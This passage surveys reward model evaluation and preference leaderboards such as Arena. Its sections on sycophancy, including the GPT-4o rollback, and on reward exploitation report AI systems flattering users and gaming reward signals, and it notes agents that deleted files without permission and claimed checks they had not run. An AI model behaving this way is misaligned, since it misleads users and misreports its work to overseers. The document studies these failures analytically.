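### When the reward model and policy don't match

A more serious problem appears in the bottom half of the table, where the three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct barely improved the policy, despite having the highest RewardBench 2 scores of all 17 and the best results in best-of-n. The policy started from a Tülu 3 model, which shares a base model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and differs only in its later training. In the matched cases, the reward model also started from a Tülu 3 model and learned from comparisons on the prompts used for PPO. Two reward models that started from Tülu 3 but learned from comparisons on other prompts also gave weaker results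 than the nine strong matched ones.

Before training, the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among this policy's answers, so their mismatch with the policy didn't prevent them from ranking those answers well. The problem must develop during training, as the policy's answers change. A smaller KL penalty didn't fix it, and the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

On the original RewardBench, all five mismatched reward models scored higher than all nine strong matched ones, so a developer who picked the top scorer would have ended up with a worse policy. Malik and colleagues recommend using the data and training method behind a high-scoring reward model to train one from one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. The evidence comes from five mismatched reward models and one policy, but following the advice costs far less than a failed training run.

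### Why some ranking errors do no harm

Accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that the harm depends on the policy. In the simplest version of their theory, training changes the policy's tendency to write answer y at this rate:

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) is its score, and V is the average score of the policy's answers. An error matters little if the policy almost never produces the answer, because π(y) is close to zero. It also usually matters little if the bad answer scores below V, because training will make that answer rarer anyway.

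Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44. Training pushes the policy toward each answer in proportion to how often it appears times how far its score is above the average. That push is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gets about 26 times the push because it is more common, and the policy can keep producing it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, that push disappears and the policy moves directly toward the excellent one.

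Shang and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts a policy's improvement in training. They trained each of four small policies against 13 reward models, with three runs per combination, and used another reward model as a proxy for true quality. They also tried a corrected accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. The corrected accuracy usually predicted improvement better, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation that low could easily be due to chance.

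How accurate a reward model is may matter less than whether the policy can exploit it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same policy against reward models of different sizes. The 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer and longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model, and the policy did better on ArenaHard, a test in which an LLM judge compares answers. A reward model with a higher RewardBench score didn't always produce a policy with a higher ArenaHard score.

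### Checking the reasons as well as the choice

Some newer reward models write an assessment of two answers before choosing one. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which scored within 1 point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each. The reward kept rising in both cases, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated with RRM-32B.

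They traced the difference to cases where the reward model chose the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the model compares a sympathetic answer with a clinical one. It correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its written explanation cites the bulleted list of advice. A policy trained on such judgments may learn to write more lists.

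The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each comparison and check whether the reward model's reasons matched. Their fidelity score counts a choice only if both the choice and the reasons are right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of right choices with wrong reasons)

On comparisons from HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had an accuracy of 74.7%, but 59.0% of its correct choices had wrong reasons. Its fidelity, the share of all comparisons it got right for the right reasons, was therefore 30.6%. Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, but a fidelity of 44.5%. Across all the reward models tested this way, the quality of the trained policy correlated more strongly with fidelity (0.947) than with accuracy on HelpSteer3 (0.366).

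The paper doesn't say how many reward models these correlations cover, but the published numbers fit seven. The gap between the correlations depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, they are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, a difference too small to mean much with six models. Two of those six had also been trained to give reasons that match the references, so they don't independently test the measure. People checked Gemini's verdicts on only 53 cases, but mostly agreed with them.

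The results of that training are more direct evidence that reasons matter. Lai and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B to make the right choice and another to make the right choice for the right reasons. The first became more accurate, but the share of its right choices with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Policies trained against the first version averaged 59.4 on eight tests, and those trained against the second averaged 61.7, both up from 53.9 before training.

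### Testing for one person's preferences

All these benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions for which the needs of the person asking were known in detail. One answer in each pair meets those needs and the other avoids them. For meeting the user's needs, human raters gave the first kind of answer an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored well for general quality, although the second was somewhat less helpful.

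The highest accuracy was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle. In the main test, the models received only the question and the answers, with nothing about the user, so they had to rely on what most people would want. When the researchers gave Gemini the user's actual needs, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Most of the errors therefore came from missing information. Adding the user's past questions, which a real product might have, generally made ordinary reward models less accurate.

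Ma and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark predicts training results. They compared six reward models using a single policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation between benchmark score and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. InternLM2-1.8B ranked last of the six on the benchmark but produced the second-best results with both methods.

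## How pairwise preference became a test of language models

When RLHF reached general-purpose models in 2022, most tests of language models had an answer key. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and is scored by the share a model answers correctly. Tests like this are easy to run and repeat, and they measure knowledge well. But they can't measure how well a model explains the moon landing to a six-year-old, because thousands of different explanations would be good.

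OpenAI's customers mostly sent requests of this second kind. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. They pointed out that researchers had built public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically. A model could therefore improve on most customer requests without scoring higher on the standard tests.

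For summaries and translations, researchers had a partial substitute for an answer key. They counted how many words and phrases an answer shared with one a person had written. Stiennon and colleagues compared a common measure of this type, ROUGE, with their labelers' choices between summaries. ROUGE matched those choices about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained only by imitation, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from models trained on human feedback.

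Asking people which of two outputs is better was already an established way to evaluate language systems. For most of the decade to 2016, an annual machine translation competition judged systems by having people rank their translations of the same sentence. In 2017 it switched to having people rate each translation from 0 to 100. To evaluate chatbots, *ACUTE-Eval* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) had people read two whole conversations and choose which speaker they would rather talk to.

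RLHF trains a model to win comparisons, so how often it wins is the obvious measure of success, and the developer already has the labelers and guidelines needed to measure it. OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by its win rate against other models. RLHF also helped produce chat models that would attempt almost any request, so people could compare them on whatever they wanted to ask.

### Blind battles on Chatbot Arena

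Chatbot Arena opened these comparisons to the public in 2023. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the names can't influence it.

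To turn these votes into a ranking, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, with one rating for each chat model. On the Elo scale used in chess, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. If A leads by 100 points, its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes that choose one answer over the other.

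| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

These percentages are win rates among decisive votes only if the ratings exclude ties. Analysts often count a tie as half a win for each side, which makes 64% an expected score rather than a win rate. If 30 of every 100 votes are ties, for example, a score of 64% means 49 wins and 21 losses, so the stronger model wins 70% of the decisive votes.

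The formula also ranks models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A leads C by 200 points and should beat it 76% of the time. That prediction assumes that a single number captures each model's strength. The assumption may not hold for a model that is excellent at code and poor at poetry, because its results depend on what visitors ask.

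As with reward scores, only the differences between ratings matter, so whoever computes them has to choose a reference point. In its 2025 data release, LMArena fixed the rating of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points and rated every other model relative to it. Arena reported in April 2026 that the average rating of the top five text models had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A model with a 500-point lead over another would win about 95% of the time.

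The leading models at any one time are much closer together, and a few votes can decide which comes first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed which model ranked first in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by reversing 3 votes chosen for maximum effect.

### The same formula trains reward models

Arena's ratings and a reward model's scores come from nearly the same calculation. For decisive votes, the two losses are:

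Arena rating: −log σ(θ_winner − θ_loser)

reward model: −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here θ is a chat model's rating before conversion to the Elo scale, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The first calculation gives each chat model a single rating for all prompts, while the second scores each answer separately. A lead of 100 Elo points is equivalent to a gap of about 0.58 between reward scores, and either one implies a 64% chance of winning.

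The same vote can be used to rank models and to train a reward model. Each row of LMArena's release contains the names of the two models, the full conversations and the result. An analyst can rank the models using only the names and results, and a developer can train a reward model using only the conversations and results.

Arena now trains models on its votes. In October 2026 it described a method that combines 5 million votes on images with rewards based on written criteria. The method raised the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's live leaderboard. The votes that trained the model and the votes that ranked it came from the same website, so the result shows that the model got better at pleasing Arena's visitors, who may not share other users' tastes.

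### From research project to business

LMArena had collected 50 million votes across text, images, video, search and web development by January 2026. By June, it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and over 10 million monthly users. There was roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so the rankings reflect the choices of people willing to vote.

Since September 2025 the company has sold AI laboratories and other businesses detailed evaluations of how models perform with its visitors. Annualized revenue from this service rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue is less predictable than subscriptions would be. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation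 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale, which supply human labelers. A laboratory can use human judgments to improve a model or to find out how good it is, and often wants to do both. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks.

### Testing agents without head-to-head votes

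A visitor can compare two short answers in a minute, but comparing the work of two agents takes far longer. Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other tools, so a visitor who asks for a working website would have to try out two websites. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the head-to-head format for agents that operate a computer. Arena took a different approach in June 2026 with Agent Arena, where each visitor works with one agent and the ranking is based on what happens during the session.

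The first version of Agent Arena used five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** the user clicks to approve or disapprove of the result.
- **Praise or complaint:** the user's messages contain more praise than complaints.
- **Steerability:** the agent makes a correction that the user asked for, and the user accepts it.
- **Bash recovery:** after causing an error on the command line, the agent needs few further commands to get past it.
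- **Tool hallucination:** the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

A simple average could mislead if some models got harder jobs than others. Arena therefore assigns the main model at random, as a medical trial assigns treatments. For each signal, it estimates:

effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across the baseline models

The baseline usually gives every model equal weight. Suppose four models succeed on 70%, 60%, 55% and 55% of tasks. Their average is 60%, so the first model has an effect of +10 points and the last two have −5 each. Arena calculates these effects separately for each signal, then averages them. It also gives recent sessions more weight.

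In one week, Agent Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, and agents ran commands in 41.1% of sessions. Arena revised the signals and their definitions in November 2026, so results from the first version may not match later ones. A separate Alignment Index, released in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

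### Language models as judges

Human votes come in too slowly to compare twenty versions of a model overnight, so in 2023 several groups began using GPT-4 as the judge instead.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), the team behind Chatbot Arena, tested the idea in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with "A".

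When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties and inconsistent verdicts lowered these figures to 66% and 63%. Because the order of the answers could bias GPT-4's verdict, the team had it judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

GPT-4 made more serious mistakes when grading mathematics. It accepted wrong solutions to problems it could solve on its own, and failed on 14 of 20 test cases. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then grade using its own solution as a reference, it failed on 3.

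The judge could also rate single answers from 1 to 10, and these ratings revealed differences that MMLU scores mostly did not show. LLaMA-13B, a base model, scored 47.0% on MMLU and 2.6 on MT-Bench. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations that users had shared, scored 52.1% and 6.4. The comparison shows that MT-Bench can detect better chat behavior, but it doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, because Vicuna's improvement came from instruction tuning.

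AlpacaFarm addressed a related problem: RLHF researchers needed fresh human judgments for each experiment, because every new training method produces new answers. Dubois, Li and colleagues used simulated annotators both to label the training comparisons and to judge the trained models. They scored each model by its win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

AlpacaFarm checked whether simulated feedback led to the right conclusions by training models with several methods, once on simulated feedback and once on real human feedback. The two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98. For a simulator, this matters more than agreement with humans on single comparisons, which was only about 65%. Errors on individual answers can average out over hundreds of instructions, as long as they don't consistently favor one method.

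The team then turned the automatic annotators and the 805 instructions into AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Its GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 69% of the time, slightly more often than a single human did. The judge cost about $14 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with about $300 for crowdworkers. Developers could get a score within minutes, although the judge's bias toward long answers soon required a correction.

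In 2023 GPT-4 was stronger than most of the models it judged. Researchers have since looked more closely at how models judge their own answers and those of related models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, to separate bias from good judgment. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, and much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were right. The harmful bias appeared mostly when the judge's own answer was wrong.

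Open-ended requests have no answer key for checking whether a language model is right to prefer its own responses, but its choices can be compared with human votes. Arena found in September 2026 that LLM judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. At that rate, a model whose responses people chose 40% of the time would choose them 68% of the time. Some of the gap could come from judges noticing errors that voters miss. Even so, a developer who wants to predict what users will prefer should not let a model judge itself.

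The bias extends to related models. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favored "student" models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model, and that this bias was harder to detect than those already known. Developers trained many open models on GPT-4's answers or labels and then tested them with GPT-4, so some of the measured improvement may have come from resemblance to the judge.

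### Voters' standards rise over time

People's standards can also change. Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and sometimes the company has changed it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether users' standards had risen instead. They used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that compared only unchanged models, which either had fixed public weights or were dated versions that companies keep unchanged, such as gpt-4-0314.

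They compared votes on the same pair of models over time:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = α_pair + β · months

The term α_pair accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only the change in verdicts on them. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years directly. The share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

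The rankings held steady in 2024, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). That share had fallen in the first months of the data, but few people were voting then, and on only a small set of models.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a voter privately rates two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and accepts anything above 5.5. The voter picks the first answer. If the threshold later rises to 6.5, the voter chooses "both are bad" instead, even though they still consider the first answer better.

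Chen and colleagues then tested other explanations:

| What might have changed | Test | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts got harder | Only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 points |
| Companies altered how they ran the models | Only models whose answer lengths stayed stable | 1.16 points |
| Arena's web page changed | Only trends between one page change and the next | 1.03 points |
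| Different people were voting | The same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Different people were voting | The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 points |

People who started voting later also arrived with higher standards. Each month's delay in a voter's first vote raised the chance of a "both are bad" verdict on the same pair by 1.25 percentage points. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

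A change in prompts is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the data contains no text. If people gradually learned which questions chatbots answer badly, the same voter would reject more answers without having become any stricter. Automatic tags for complexity and subject might miss this. But under one standard set of assumptions, unmeasured differences in prompts could explain the whole trend only if their influence were about 36 times as strong as that of the prompt features the researchers measured. The votes also can't show whether people wanted better answers or just noticed more flaws.

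Across the platform, voters' standards rose roughly as much as the models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

These results favor comparisons as training data. A record of which answer won should mean much the same in 2024 as in 2023. Absolute labels, such as a thumbs-up or a rating from 1 to 7, are less stable. At the average rate, the share of pairs that voters reject outright would rise by about 21 percentage points in a year, though among pairs with at least six months of votes the rise was slower, equivalent to about 13 points a year. Suppose a developer pools two years of thumbs-up labels, and the newer labels are mostly for a newer model's answers. The reward model could learn that the newer model's style is bad, when the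 only difference is that people had become harder to please.

Chen and colleagues recommend including some unchanged models in every round of evaluation. If voters reject a reference model's answers 15% of the time in January and 25% in July, the extra 10 points measure the change in standards, and the developer can subtract them from July's other results. They tested this on 18 models, using votes on other models to estimate the shift, and the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Harder prompts would also affect all models at once, so the correction works whatever caused the shift but doesn't identify the cause.

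Whether to make the correction depends on what the labels are for. Developers need a fixed standard to tell whether a model has changed, but they need the current standard if they want to satisfy today's users. A frozen LLM judge provides a fixed standard because its threshold doesn't rise with experience, though its verdicts may gradually diverge from what people expect.

Agent Arena faces this problem because approval, praise and complaints are absolute judgments. Comparing models that ran in the same weeks cancels out any shift they share, but a model whose sessions mostly came earlier, when users were easier to please, would still look better than it should compared with a newer one.

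## How preference training distorts preference tests, and the corrections

A preference test works as long as the features that win votes are the ones that make an answer good. Training a model on the same kind of judgment later used to test it weakens that link, because the model learns whatever wins, which may include length and a confident tone as well as accuracy. Its score can then rise without any gain in quality. Gao and colleagues could detect this in their overoptimization experiments because they had a second reward model to check against. On a public leaderboard, votes are the final measure, so researchers need other evidence to detect the distortion.

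### Length and formatting

Judges often prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are too short or have grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji found this in *Style Over Substance*, where they had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Another paper, *Style Outweighs Substance*, reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

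Reward models can learn this taste from the data, and training then exaggerates it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model built on StackExchange votes. The language model's answers became longer and worse.

AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge to compute win rates, was easy to game with long answers. Its developers showed this by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with itself. When they told it to be concise, it won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers. When they told it to be verbose, it won 64.3%. In 2024 they introduced a length-controlled win rate, based on a regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

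log-odds of winning = difference in quality + effect of length + effect of the instruction

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. With this correction, the concise and verbose versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Because Arena's voters like long answers too, the higher correlation shows that the judge's preferences moved closer to people's, but not necessarily that its judgments became more accurate.

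Arena corrects its own ratings in a similar way, by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ·s)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two models' ratings, s measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. Arena estimates the ratings and γ together, then ranks the models by the ratings alone.

Suppose that length is the only feature, and that s is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. The votes might look like this:

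| Battles | Decisive votes | Share won by A |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 900 | 60% |
| B's answer is longer | 100 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 57.5% |

Without the correction, A leads by 53 Elo points. With it, the formula has to match both rows:

θ_A − θ_B + γ = log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

θ_A − θ_B − γ = log(0.35/0.65) = −0.62

Adding the equations and halving gives θ_A − θ_B = −0.11, which makes γ = 0.51. At equal length, A would win only 47% of the votes, so it now trails B by 19 Elo points. A led before the correction because its answers were usually longer.

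The version Arena uses also counts headings, lists and bold text. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced it in *Does style matter?* (2024) after people asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The correction can discount real differences in quality. If an answer is longer because it covers a danger that the other answer missed, voters may be rewarding the warning, but the regression will attribute part of their preference to length. The list of features is also never complete. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Arena acknowledges that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated for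 reasons the data doesn't show.

Arena stopped using style control by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The same method can correct for other biases, and in May 2026 Arena added terms for a tendency to favor the answer on the left and for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also controls for style, according to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

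All these methods correct the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still teach the model to write long answers.

### Testing many variants in private

A company can also raise its ranking by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 providers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena that its open models appeared too rarely.

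Choosing the best of many variants raises the score in two ways. Each rating depends partly on chance because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several ratings is probably inflated by chance. The variants may also differ in how much Arena's visitors like them, in which case the company finds the one they like best. The effect of chance disappears as new votes arrive, but the real difference in popularity remains.

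Singh and colleagues tested both effects on the live site. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that this gap is well within the margin of error, which is about 20 points on each score. A company could still publish the higher score, though. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

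The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena rightly objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The best of 10 random draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the assumed spread doubles the gain.

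LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rating based on 3,000 decisive votes between well-matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so by chance alone the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average. LMArena's estimate therefore seems reasonable for identical variants, but it leaves out the advantage of finding a version that suits Arena's visitors.

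Llama 4 Maverick is an example of that advantage. In early April 2025 it entered Arena's leaderboard in second place, which puzzled users who thought several lower-ranked models were better, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The version on Arena was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could read the winning answers, and added the public version to the site. TechCrunch reported that the public version ranked 32nd.

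Arena still defends testing before release, arguing that if such testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing" (quoted in The Decoder). This is fair if the company releases the model it tested and if what Arena's voters choose is good for them.

### Access to Arena's data

Every battle also gives the model's developer a prompt from a real user, and sometimes a vote. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Private variants collect prompts too. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

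LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, whereas it understood the paper to claim 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

The data is useful partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, which uses an LLM to judge answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts.

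| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena. LMArena objects that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings have closely matched Arena's in the past, but they may not match for a model trained on Arena data.

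The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, because a model can get better at open-ended requests without improving on a multiple-choice test. To distinguish real improvement from overfitting, researchers would need to test the model on open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena.

### The rules Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the policy that LMArena (2025) published in May of that year.

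| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Arena shares unreleased models' results only with the provider |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Every provider may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | Arena may retire a model when newer or cheaper ones outdo it |
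| Show models mainly where more votes would reduce uncertainty | New models and the current top ten appear more often |
| List every removed model | Arena has kept a public list since June 2025 |

The last recommendation responded to the finding that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena had officially retired only 47. Removing models can distort the ratings when visitors' requests change. For example, a model removed while most prompts are in English will keep too low a rating if it would have done well on the Russian prompts that arrive later. Its old results will also still affect its former opponents' ratings.

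Arena addressed lucky scores separately. Under the May policy, if a provider tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena labeled the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model it had tested anonymously before release. Since July 2025 its policy has also been to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so others can recalculate the ratings.

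Both labels deal only with luck. Because the unsuccessful variants remain private, outsiders still can't tell how many versions a company tried.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

Even a fair vote can favor the wrong answer if people prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

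The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer is the person being flattered, and sees no franker answer beside it. In the comparisons that earlier sections described, a paid labeler usually judges two answers to someone else's question and has less reason to enjoy the praise.

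OpenAI's tests gave mostly good results before the launch:

- Its automatic evaluations, including tests of behavior, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test used thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same signal that OpenAI had added to training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than its testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

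The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems, such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to offer users an optional early trial and to give hands-on testing more weight. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when people later regret taking bad advice, but less when they never learn it was bad.

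### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on biased labels makes a model more sycophantic. If labelers favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher. Under light optimization, sycophancy increases whenever answers that endorse a user's false claim score higher on average than answers that correct it.

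The size of the increase follows from the ideal policy in the first section, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). Suppose a user states something false, the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score half a point higher. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that almost never agrees with the false claim has little sycophancy to amplify. If it initially agrees 1% of the time, the same training raises that to 2.7%. But this protection depends on mild optimization. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise 148-fold, and 1% becomes 60%.

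Strong optimization can increase sycophancy even when answers that correct the user score higher on average than answers that agree. A few agreeable answers with extremely high scores are enough to cause this, because optimization weights answers exponentially by score. A developer who compares only average scores would miss these answers.

Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward models often gave higher scores to agreement, and that this bias changed the policy's behavior in every setup they tried. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty, half a point in the example, is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. It is suitable for false claims, but applying it to true ones as well would make the model less likely to agree with users who are right.

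Newer models still change some answers under light pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, although the question contains no new information. The researchers suggest that RLHF taught the models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, but they could not examine the models' internals to check. Some of the changes may be genuine corrections, so these percentages are upper limits on how often the models simply gave in.

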